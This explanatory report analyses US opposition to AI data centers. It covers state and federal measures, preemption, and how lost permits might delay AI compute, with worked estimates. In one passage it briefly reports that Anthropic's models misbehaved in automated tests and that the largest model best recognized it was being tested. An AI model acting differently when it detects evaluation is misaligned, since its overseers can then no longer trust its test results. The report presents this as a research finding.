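The companies the bill targets object more to its scope than to its principle. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* reports that the Data Center Coalition, the main trade group, criticized the committee for dropping factories and other large power users from the bill. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* quotes Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, calling this bill and related ones "not nearly enough". He supports a national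 moratorium on data centers. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that by September, critics in Congress had found no obvious next step.

New Jersey went further than the House bill. In July Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three laws on electricity costs. According to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from supporters of New York's bill, the laws create a separate rate-setting process for data centers, end a bonus profit that utilities got for belonging to the regional grid, and require new state approvals for some power lines that customers pay for.

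### What a successor could undo

| Measure | Kind | Main requirement | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | Temporary pause, with a one-time review | The state holds permits at 50 megawatts and above until it finishes a study | The governor |
| New York's bill (not yet signed) | Temporary pause, cost rule, review requirement | One-year pause at 20 megawatts and above, separate rates, hearings on later permits | The pause ends by itself; the legislature can repeal the rest |
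| Pennsylvania's order | Disclosure rule, cost rule, review requirement | Local approval comes first, and developers meet the GRID standards or take a slower route | The governor, except for the yearly reports |
| New Jersey's laws | Cost rule | Regulators set data center rates separately | The legislature |
| House bill (not law) | Cost rule | States consider making data centers pay the full cost of upgrades | Congress; any state could decline the standard |
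| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Voluntary cost promise | Companies pay for their power and grid upgrades | Any company that signed |

New York's pause does not count as durable, because it ends when the state finishes the study. Pennsylvania's order does, because it lasts until someone ends it, but one official can do that without a hearing or a vote. That makes it much easier to end than the 1956 requirement to hold hearings, which only Congress can repeal. New Jersey's laws come closest to the statutes that followed the freeway revolts.

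New Jersey's laws and the federal bill that came nearest to passing deal with costs, probably because cost rules please almost everyone. Households get some protection from higher bills, legislators can still support AI, and large technology companies have already promised to pay. But a company that pays in full may still build wherever it has permission, just as a state could still build a freeway after agreeing to put noise walls and plazas beside it. A cost rule can stop weak proposals whose developers cannot provide the required guarantees, but it does much less to stop a company like Microsoft.

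It is also early to compare data centers with freeways. About 17 years passed between San Francisco's first vote against a freeway and the 1973 highway act, while the first state measures on data centers are months old. New York's bill could still become law.

### When states override local refusals

A state creates its local governments and can usually take back the powers it gives them. A 2025 West Virginia law, for example, bars counties and cities from applying zoning, noise or lighting rules to data centers that the state has certified as high-impact. The state also takes most of the property tax revenue from these projects and uses much of it to reduce income taxes, while the host county keeps 30%.

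Texas has overridden local refusals of oil and gas drilling. In November 2014, 59% of voters in Denton backed a ban on hydraulic fracturing, a method of drilling for oil and gas. An industry group and a state agency sued the next day. In May 2015 the legislature took most power over drilling away from cities, and Denton repealed its ban the following month.

The data center ban in San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, now faces a challenge too. Larger Texas cities hold any power the state has not removed, while counties have only the powers the state has given them, so San Marcos starts from a stronger legal position than Hill County. But Denton also had a city's broad powers, and the legislature took only six months to remove its power to ban fracking.

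Courts can limit bans without a new law. Pennsylvania's courts have long held that a municipality must allow every lawful land use somewhere, unless it has a strong reason to exclude one. Shapiro's deputy chief of staff, Sam Robinson, defended local control of siting but said the state did not want to make data centers impossible everywhere, and mentioned parts of Pennsylvania with one house per square mile.

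Christian Britschgi, who writes about zoning for the libertarian magazine Reason, argued in September 2026 that states are unlikely to override local restrictions on data centers. Housing advocates have persuaded state legislatures to override local zoning because state lawmakers generally support growth more than city councils do. Britschgi thinks data centers lack this advantage because state politicians have turned against them along with the public. He cites polls in which large majorities oppose a data center in their community, and governors who once welcomed the industry but now restrict it.

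The governors' orders support his argument better than the polls do. Someone who opposes a data center nearby may be happy for the state to put one in another county, especially if it brings tax revenue. People often feel the same way about apartment buildings, and legislatures have still overridden local bans on those. Data centers seem different because few statewide politicians now want to be seen forcing one on anyone. Even so, West Virginia's law, passed before opinion turned, remains in force until the legislature repeals it. Other states could preempt local bans quietly, for example by presenting a statewide standard as consumer protection and forbidding counties to exceed it.

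### Federal orders, federal land and the case for override

To reduce federal obstacles to data centers, President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for large projects, identify more actions that need no environmental study, and make federal land available. He also told them to presume that federal funding does not by itself make a project subject to federal environmental review if it covers less than half the cost. A data center could therefore receive substantial federal help without the hearings and impact statements that came with federal money for interstate highways.

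Building on federal land avoids most local zoning. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. But a company on federal land often still needs water or power from nearby utilities, and some state environmental rules can apply to it. The lease is a federal decision that opponents can challenge, as they did with the project near Boulder City, Nevada.

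These measures do not affect a county that refuses to rezone private land. Congress would have to pass a law to override that refusal, and Britschgi cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. The Act lets local governments decide where cell towers go, within limits. They may not effectively prohibit wireless service, and they must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons supported by evidence. They also may not reject a tower over the health or environmental effects of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers would make outright bans illegal but leave limits on noise, height and distance from homes largely intact.

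Supporters of a stronger federal role argue that the benefits of AI are national while the objections are local. They worry that local refusals will let China take the lead, and think hundreds of different local rules make building slow and expensive. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, made the China argument against a national moratorium. Trump wrote in August 2026 that communities that reject data centers would end up "backwards and poor".

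The case for override depends on how much local refusals reduce total construction. If developers can move to another county, Washington has little reason to impose an unpopular rule. If they cannot find enough sites, the case for federal override becomes stronger, so successful local opposition could make preemption more likely.

Opponents reply that the people near a data center live with its noise and may share their water supply with it, so they should decide whether its benefits are worth having. Congress can invalidate a zoning ban, but it can't easily order a local water authority like the one in Ypsilanti to serve a data center, for the same constitutional reason that it can't order state regulators to adopt a rate.

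In December 2025 President Trump asked advisers to draft a federal law overriding many state laws on AI, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reform.

### What could replace highway money

Congress imposed duties on states by making them conditions of federal highway funding. A state that refused to hold a hearing could lose the federal money that covered 90% of the cost of an Interstate.

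For data centers, the nearest equivalent to highway money is the tax break, usually granted by states. Pennsylvania exempts data center equipment from its 6% sales tax, so a developer that rejects the GRID standards pays $60 million more on a billion dollars of equipment. That is a real cost, but much smaller than what a state risked by refusing highway money. Congress could also attach conditions to federal tax benefits. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of servers in the year they start using them. Because this mostly delays their taxes, the threat of losing the deduction would also be weaker than the threat of losing highway money.

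Electricity probably gives Washington more influence. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the rules of regional grids, so it can affect projects that receive no subsidy and need no federal permit. PJM has asked the commission to approve a plan under which data centers that do not bring their own power could lose service when electricity is short, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*. The rule would apply across PJM's whole region, and no county could waive it. But the commission's job is to keep rates reasonable and the grid reliable, so residents could not easily raise objections there about noise, land or AI.

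Companies could also avoid that influence by leaving the grid. Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026) describes bills by Representative Nick Begich and Senator Tom Cotton that would exempt off-grid power systems for data centers and factories from federal regulation. Rules that make companies pay for their own power plants may encourage this move, since those companies have less reason to connect to the grid. Off-grid companies would still need air pollution permits for gas turbines, usually from a state agency.

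In one way Congress has more power over data centers than it had over freeways. States built the freeways, and Congress used money partly because it could not order states to act. Congress can regulate private companies directly, as it did when it set safety and pollution standards for carmakers. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data center construction nationwide, which would work without a subsidy. But the bill lacks votes. Long and Webb reported in July that most Democrats in Congress had not supported the idea and that most Republicans preferred the companies' pledge.

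Highway opponents also had regular chances to change the law. Federal highway funding ran out every few years, so Congress had to pass a new highway bill, and members who wanted a park rule or a second hearing could add it to legislation that almost everyone wanted. Private data centers don't depend on such a bill, so their opponents have to find a majority for a separate law or attach their demands to another bill that must pass, such as a state budget or the renewal of a tax break.

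## Whether fewer permits would slow or redirect AI

Refusing a data center leaves an AI company with less compute only if the company can't get the same capacity elsewhere. Even then, the effect on AI depends on how quickly better methods make up for the loss. People who want Washington to override local refusals and people who hope those refusals will slow AI both assume that a refusal reduces the compute available to AI companies.

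### Where refused projects go

A local refusal can change a project's design without stopping or moving it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center called Project Blue, which would have used city water for cooling. The site lay outside the city limits, so the developer kept it and switched to a design that needs little water. State regulators approved the project's power contract that December.

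In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. Three months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft already had a campus, approved 15 more data center buildings for the company. Microsoft may have wanted those buildings anyway. Large companies plan many sites at once, which makes it hard to tell whether one replaced another.

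Other projects end. According to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*, landowners in a village in Brown County, Wisconsin, turned down offers of up to $120,000 an acre, and the developer, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, gave up. The council in New Brunswick, New Jersey, changed a redevelopment plan to require a park where a data center might have gone. But we can't tell from a developer's withdrawal whether the AI company that would have rented the building rented another one. Miklian considers the follow-up period in his data too short to separate abandoned projects from those that moved.

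Data center projects are easier to move than most large building projects. Training a model requires chips, power and a network connection but no nearby customers, so a company can do it in a remote county or another state. Some state governments welcome the projects. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* mentions a Utah data center that officials approved over local objections, although it would use more than twice as much energy as the whole state does now. Companies might also build on federal land.

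A state that welcomes data centers can still run short of grid capacity. Texas has paused new connections while regulators audit the backlog, according to Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026).

Companies can also build abroad. OpenAI and its partners, for example, are developing a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The federal government has required licenses to export the most advanced chips there, so it has much more direct control over this option than over a move from one American county to another.

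### What else makes data centers late

Tom's Hardware reports that half of all planned US data centers are behind schedule. The article is about local opposition, but the figure covers every kind of delay. In the record quarter that Heatmap counted, only about 1% of planned data centers were canceled after local opposition. Opposition also delays many projects without ending them, so its share of the delays is higher than that. Still, shortages of power and equipment are probably the more common cause. Developers can wait years for a grid connection, and manufacturers have quoted waits of two years or more for large transformers.

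The scarcest input limits how much compute gets built, so the effect of refusing a site depends on what is scarce. If there are too few transformers or gas turbines, refusing one site frees equipment for another, and the country ends up with about the same compute in a different place. If there are plenty of chips but too few approved sites with power, each refusal leaves some chips idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described something like the second situation in November 2025, when he said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with electricity.

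Nadella's remark doesn't show how much of the shortage comes from permits. A site is useful only if it has both power and permission, and a project can lose either one. The number of places with spare power is also limited, so if many of them adopted bans, developers would find it harder to move a refused project elsewhere. On this view, scattered refusals have little effect on the industry until they cover a large share of the good sites, after which each additional refusal has a much larger effect.

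Delaying a data center is expensive even if the company eventually builds it, because AI chips lose value as better ones appear and lenders still expect interest. The Week cites a note, first reported by Axios, in which the investment bank Jefferies told clients that canceled projects were "sapping confidence" among AI investors. Refusals could therefore reduce compute by making it harder to raise money, even for projects nobody opposes. AI data centers have many possible sites and strong demand, as cars did, but delays are very expensive for their builders, as they were for builders of reactors.

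### From fewer buildings to less compute for AI companies

The leading AI companies can still get more compute by outbidding other users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If total supply fell by 5%, these three could keep all they had by paying more, and other buyers would get less.

That protection will weaken. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* forecasts that the top companies will take a much larger share of AI compute within a few years, after which they can't grow much faster than total compute production. Speeding up production would be hard, because the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The same number of refused sites could therefore matter more in 2029 than in 2026.

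Growth on this scale makes small losses hard to notice. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July through September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

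A company that runs short of compute must decide what to cut. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Such a company could protect its research for a while by raising prices or limiting how much people use its models. Customers would notice quickly, because demand for AI output is already growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI. The shortage might therefore slow the use of AI before it slowed the development of better models. But a company can't cut its customers off for long, since their payments help to fund the research.

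### How quickly better methods make up a loss

Suppose a company loses a share *s* of its compute, and algorithmic progress multiplies what each unit of compute can achieve by *g* every year. After *t* years the company has (1 − *s*) × *g*^*t* times the effective compute it started with. It is back where it started when this equals 1, which happens after

t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

years. The company doesn't catch up with its old schedule at that point, because without the loss it would have improved in the meantime. It stays *t* years behind.

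The result depends heavily on *g*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a statistical model to 1,324 test scores, placing 179 AI models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty so that old and new models could be compared even if they had never taken the same tests. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. An earlier study also led by Ho, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute required halved about every eight months, which is roughly a 2.8-fold reduction a year.

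Patel and Han (2026) estimate a slower rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 1.9-fold a year. The experiments were tiny by industry standards and left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The true rate at the leading companies is probably higher.

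| Efficiency gain per year | Delay if 5% of compute is lost | 20% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 0.3 months | 1.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 2.8-fold (the 2024 study) | 0.6 months | 2.6 months | 8.0 months |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 1.0 month | 4.2 months | 13.2 months |

At the record pace Heatmap reported, cancellations after local opposition would reach 3% to 5% of planned data centers in a year. In the unlikely case that all of that became lost compute, the delay would be between about six days and a month. A 20% loss of compute would require something like a national moratorium, or bans in most of the places with spare power. At Ho's rate, that loss would cause a delay of about six weeks. Anthropic has chosen to postpone pretraining its next model by at least that long.

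The calculation also assumes that compute is otherwise constant. If a company's compute keeps quadrupling each year after a one-time loss of 20%, the delay falls to less than a month. Refusals would cause a longer delay if they slowed the growth of compute. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, a company whose compute tripled each year instead of quadrupling would reach a three-year goal about three and a half months late.

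Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, which supports the view that methods have mattered more than hardware. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best available. According to a Chinese-language account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run.

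By a rough calculation, training a leading model requires little building. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically achieves about 40% of that. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish 10^26 operations in about a month and draw about 140 megawatts, half the capacity of Nebius's data center in Birmingham. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Stopping even a dozen sites would not prevent a well-funded company from training a leading model somewhere it already operates.

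### Why the delay could be longer

Finding better methods also takes compute. Kaplan makes this point too, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. A training run of 10^26 operations can therefore be the final step of a search that uses much more compute in total.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains the dependence with a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Researchers propose ideas, and compute tests them, so neither is much use without the other:

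software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company loses a share *s* of its research compute and has the same staff, progress slows to (1 − *s*)^0.45 of its former rate. For a 20% loss that is about 90%, and for a 50% loss about 73%. The company loses the compute once and then also improves more slowly. Reaching the point it would have reached after one year now takes

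[1 + ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)] / (1 − s)^0.45

years. At Ho's sixfold rate, a company that loses 20% is almost 3 months behind by then, about twice the figure in the table. A company that loses half its compute is nearly 11 months behind, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the shortage lasts.

These figures may be too low, because the labor in Tadepalli's equation includes AI systems that do research, which also run on compute. If all the labor were AI and shrank along with the compute, a 20% loss of compute would put the company almost 5 months behind after a year's worth of progress. The exponents are also guesses, although Tadepalli says his conclusion about Anthropic doesn't depend on the exact equation.

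Some methods also work better at large scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, gains a larger advantage over the older design it replaced as training grows. A company with less compute would then benefit less from the same discoveries. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. Because the gain grows over such a wide range, a 20% cut in compute would change it very little. The effect matters mainly for a company or country with many times less compute than its rivals.

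### China and the argument over compute as a brake

Two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, argue in Roll Call that outright bans threaten national security. China has set a target of $1.4 trillion for its AI industry and plans to double its data center capacity by 2030. "A ban here does not stop AI from being built," they write. They say that towns with bans give up construction jobs and tax revenue, and that the country risks giving up its lead.

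The American lead over China is large, at least in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. If the US lost 20% of its compute and China's stayed the same, the national ratio would fall to about seven to one. Losing half would reduce it to 4.5 to one. Local opposition near its current level would hardly change the ratio.

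Parrack wants the United States to slow its most advanced research for safety reasons, and thinks the resulting loss would be acceptable. His reasoning gives opponents of data centers only limited support. He would limit the compute that companies use for research while they go on building and using AI, because he considers the American advantage in compute more valuable than the few months' lead in research. A ban on new data centers would reduce the compute advantage. He also lists ways his argument could fail, for example if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or if controls on chip exports break down.

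Slower American research could also slow China's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and could also steal models or methods. If American models were weaker, there would be less to copy. The effect would be small if China already has enough compute and good enough researchers to continue on its own, and it depends on fewer permits actually slowing companies' research, not just leading them to build elsewhere.

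The case for slowing AI by limiting compute is that other parts of AI development are harder to block. Researchers can share a method by email, and a company can release a new model without asking anyone, but a large data center needs land, power and permits. Lila Shroff of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week, says opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude, but they can speak against a new building at a council meeting.

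Kaplan's figures weaken the argument. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called them bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the 2026 Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Both readings fit what Anthropic has published.

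Larsen and Dean still think compute can slow AI, but they would control how companies use it. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an auditor would check the disclosures, and no more than 15% could go to making models more capable. They estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. In their example company, cutting that share from 64% to 15% removes more than three-quarters of the compute for this research. The rest of the compute would remain available for customers and safety work. No plausible number of refused sites would remove as much research compute.

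### Who can build, and what they build

Refusing permits is more likely to change who controls AI than to stop it. Companies with permits, grid connections and existing campuses gain when new sites become scarce, because their capacity becomes more valuable. Conditions such as paying for new power plants are easier for Microsoft to meet than for a start-up. If compute is short, universities and small companies will lose it before the largest AI companies, which can pay more. Residents who object to the power of large technology companies could therefore help increase that power by blocking data centers.

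Scarcity can also encourage efficiency. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 under American limits on chip exports, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 31 million on a similar chip. The limits were not the only reason for the difference, but they gave DeepSeek a strong motive to use less computing, and it published its methods for others to use. Chinese companies stayed no more than a few months behind American ones despite the limits. Having fewer data center sites would give American companies a similar motive to be efficient.

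An efficient company doesn't necessarily want less compute, though. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said the company leads with significantly less compute and capital than its competitors, yet its spending on compute still quadruples every year. Efficient models are cheaper to run, so people use them more. They also fit into smaller data centers, which makes AI harder to control by restricting data center construction. A compute shortage that pushed companies toward efficiency could therefore weaken later campaigns against data centers.

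Refusing permits might also change how companies train models. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, works best on a very large group of closely connected chips, while much of reinforcement learning can be spread over smaller sites. Rules that stop the largest campuses but allow smaller ones would favor reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about a similar shift if governments or companies limit pretraining alone. According to 机器之心, he reports that among four Claude models that went through later training together, those with larger pretrained bases misbehaved less in Anthropic's automated tests. Misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the model with the smallest base to 2.67 for the one with the largest.

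Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested. A training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 140 megawatts for a month, so limits on data center size would have to be common and strict to change how anyone trains a model.

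## Whether opposition to buildings becomes a say over AI

Refused permits probably reduce AI companies' compute only slightly, but they can put pressure on politicians. A council that turns down a data center might encourage its state or Congress to regulate AI itself, much as fights over freeways helped persuade Congress to protect parks. Whether that happens depends partly on what opponents want. A developer can change the cooling system to satisfy people worried about water, but that won't satisfy people who object to AI.

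### What opponents object to

Americans turned against data centers within a year. In two Heatmap polls cited by Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, registered voters went from evenly split over a data center near them in August 2025 to opposing one by 71% to 21% in May 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also found 71% opposed in March, compared with 53% opposed to a nuclear power plant in their area.

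In April Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned the resources a data center uses, 16% mentioned pollution, and about a fifth each mentioned local quality of life and costs such as higher bills. Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI. The range is wide because Gallup had two categories for AI, and some people may have been counted in both.

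Online arguments follow a similar pattern. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers by stance. Of the arguments against data centers, 42.8% were about resources, 34.2% about the choice of sites and secrecy around it, 13% about politics, and 8% about holding politicians and companies accountable.

The reasons people give for opposing data centers may not be their real reasons. The LessWrong post *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that people dislike AI, large technology companies and new construction, and then seize on whatever objection is at hand. One way to test this is to ask about data centers with different purposes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers, did this with the polling firm Public First in August. *Data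 Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that Americans favored building more data centers for online banking and video streaming by 42% to 24%, while 31% favored and 33% opposed building more to train AI models.

Those questions were about building in America rather than nearby, so they leave out most local worries. Even so, the purpose of the building changed the answers considerably. A randomized experiment at the University of Virginia, which compared a data center with a warehouse, a nuclear plant and a landfill, had a similar result. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weighed the pros and cons of the other three but treated a data center as a chance to judge the AI industry.

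But dislike of AI doesn't explain why opposition grew so fast in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one from June and July. Opposition to a local data center rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference too small to count as a change.

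Annenberg also found that people who use AI heavily oppose data centers about as much as people who never use it (60% versus 64%), although they are much less pessimistic about AI (29% versus 54%). This is weaker evidence than it seems that the two attitudes are separate. If pessimists about AI were 30 points more likely than everyone else to oppose a local data center, the 25-point gap in pessimism would produce a gap in opposition of only 7 or 8 points. With a few hundred people in each group, Annenberg couldn't reliably have distinguished a gap of 8 points from the 4 points it found.

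Masley attributes the surge to years of news coverage about water, electricity and noise. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports polling consistent with this, in which the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year. Masley also doubts that people are punishing technology companies, because most Americans like Amazon and Google, and Amazon's warehouses are popular.

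Dislike of AI probably makes data centers less popular than other large buildings, but local and environmental worries account for most of the recent growth in opposition. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to direct the protests at AI, because the newest opponents may be the easiest to satisfy with a better site.

### Conditions attached to a permit

A council that approves a data center can set conditions, and voters say they would like some of them to cover AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. In the survey, 57% would keep out a local data center with no rules specific to AI, and 21% would allow it. If the data center came with safety rules, 47% would accept it and 38% would not. The project was hypothetical, and respondents may have been endorsing safety in general.

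Pennsylvania's GRID standards, the most ambitious real conditions so far, secured promises on power, jobs and public meetings. Neither they nor Birmingham's rules restrict what a company trains or runs in a data center.

The law makes it hard for a local government to go further. Zoning powers generally cover the effects of using land, such as noise, traffic and drainage. Since 1987 the Supreme Court has required that land or money a government demands in return for a permit relate to the harm the project would do. A council that ordered a company to test its AI models before release would struggle to show that the tests had anything to do with the site.

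A government has more freedom when it makes a deal, for example by selling land, granting a tax break or buying services. The AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation*, part of a guide for opponents of data centers, recommends binding accountability conditions that would let officials reject or void a contract if a company can't meet them. But the company that signs may be a property developer like the one in Saline, Michigan, which doesn't control what its tenants build. Few counties employ anyone who could check whether an AI company was meeting such conditions.

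### Concessions by companies

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is the largest concession the companies have made as a group, and it covers only electricity costs. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Amazon and Google have also described ways to cut the water their data centers use. These offers address the complaints Gallup's respondents made most often. None changes which models the companies train or when they release them.

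Companies may also be able to pay for consent. The University of Virginia researchers asked more than 3,200 adults about a data center in their community, and asked those who didn't support it what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). About 22% wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any amount. People with higher incomes wanted larger rebates.

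The institute calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a typical county would cost $240 million, or 1.5% of the $16 billion cost of the Saline project. The survey was hypothetical, and half of the nonsupporters wanted more than the median. Still, it suggests that a wealthy company could buy a good deal of local support without changing anything about AI.

### Votes that push legislators

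Local votes have been the most successful way to stop buildings. Voters in Monterey Park, California, passed a permanent ban on data centers, which supporters defended on grounds of air, water and health, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The ban covers one city and doesn't affect AI companies' sites elsewhere. The November ballot measures were similar victories on a larger scale.

Such votes could still change what legislators think is safe to support. Alexander (2026), in *American opposition to AI grows*, cites a New York Times analysis of the midterm campaigns in which the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called the movement "bottom up", with politicians following their voters. The clearest results are the state measures of 2026, which pause construction or decide who pays for electricity.

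The AI industry seems to expect the argument to spread. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political fund that began with $140 million to elect AI-friendly candidates. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly gave $50 million each. Employees of AI companies started a much smaller fund, the Guardrails Alliance, to support stronger oversight.

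By early December 2026, members of Congress had also proposed bills that would directly regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, but none had become law. Data center politics may have helped these bills by making AI an issue in ordinary campaigns, but the evidence is circumstantial. Annenberg found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and that this share did not change between spring and summer, while opposition to data centers jumped. Legislators could therefore already appeal to a large majority who wanted more AI regulation. Warnings from AI companies' own leaders gave them another reason to act.

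### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies from building or expanding AI data centers until Congress passes a comprehensive law on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors.

The bill's stated reasons are mostly about AI. According to *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, the bill's findings open with warnings from industry leaders, including Elon Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon". They also include a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

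The pause could end only if the future law met conditions on both AI and the buildings. For AI, *The AI Infrastructure Clash*, a newsletter article, lists government review of new products for safety, and policies to limit job losses and share the wealth that automation creates. The buildings would have to avoid raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and union workers would have to build them. Converge Digest adds that the bill would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. That would partly address the worry that a national pause would send the chips abroad.

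At present, companies can keep building data centers while Congress fails to agree on AI rules. Under the moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the same deadlock would keep construction paused, so the companies would have a strong reason to want a law. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which only legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium" can lift it.

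The clause is weaker than it sounds. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could end the pause without adopting any safeguards. The bill also has to pass, and a majority willing to freeze construction to get AI rules could pass the rules directly. Supporters might answer that a freeze is easier to write and explain than a detailed AI law. But the Associated Press, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

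In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes the measure as a pause in the development of AI, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centers.

### Organizations that outlast the fight

The freeway revolts had their widest effect on transportation funding after local groups formed a national coalition. Data center opponents have begun to organize nationally too, and held a nationwide protest on July 18, 2026. The best example of a lasting organization is probably Food & Water Watch, an environmental group much older than the dispute. In December 2025 it led more than 230 groups in asking Congress for a national moratorium. Sanders called for one the same month, so the groups may have won support for their demand in Congress, though it has not become law.

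Its political arm, Food and Water Action, objects in *The People Have Spoken* both to what data centers do to communities and to what "unregulated AI is doing to society". But the group works mainly on food, water and energy, and it could turn to other campaigns if data centers became cleaner. The Guardrails Alliance is devoted entirely to AI policy, but its founders work in the industry, and it has no base in the towns that are fighting data centers.

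### The argument from leverage

Astra Taylor, a writer who helped found the debtors' organization the Debt Collective, and Saul Levin made the best-known case for these fights in The Guardian in the spring of 2026. Summarizing it in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor argues that companies have spread AI through society without asking anyone, with the Trump administration's support. In her view, people who can't pay lobbyists or call the president can influence these companies only by disrupting something the companies need. AI companies need data centers, which have to be built in somebody's community.

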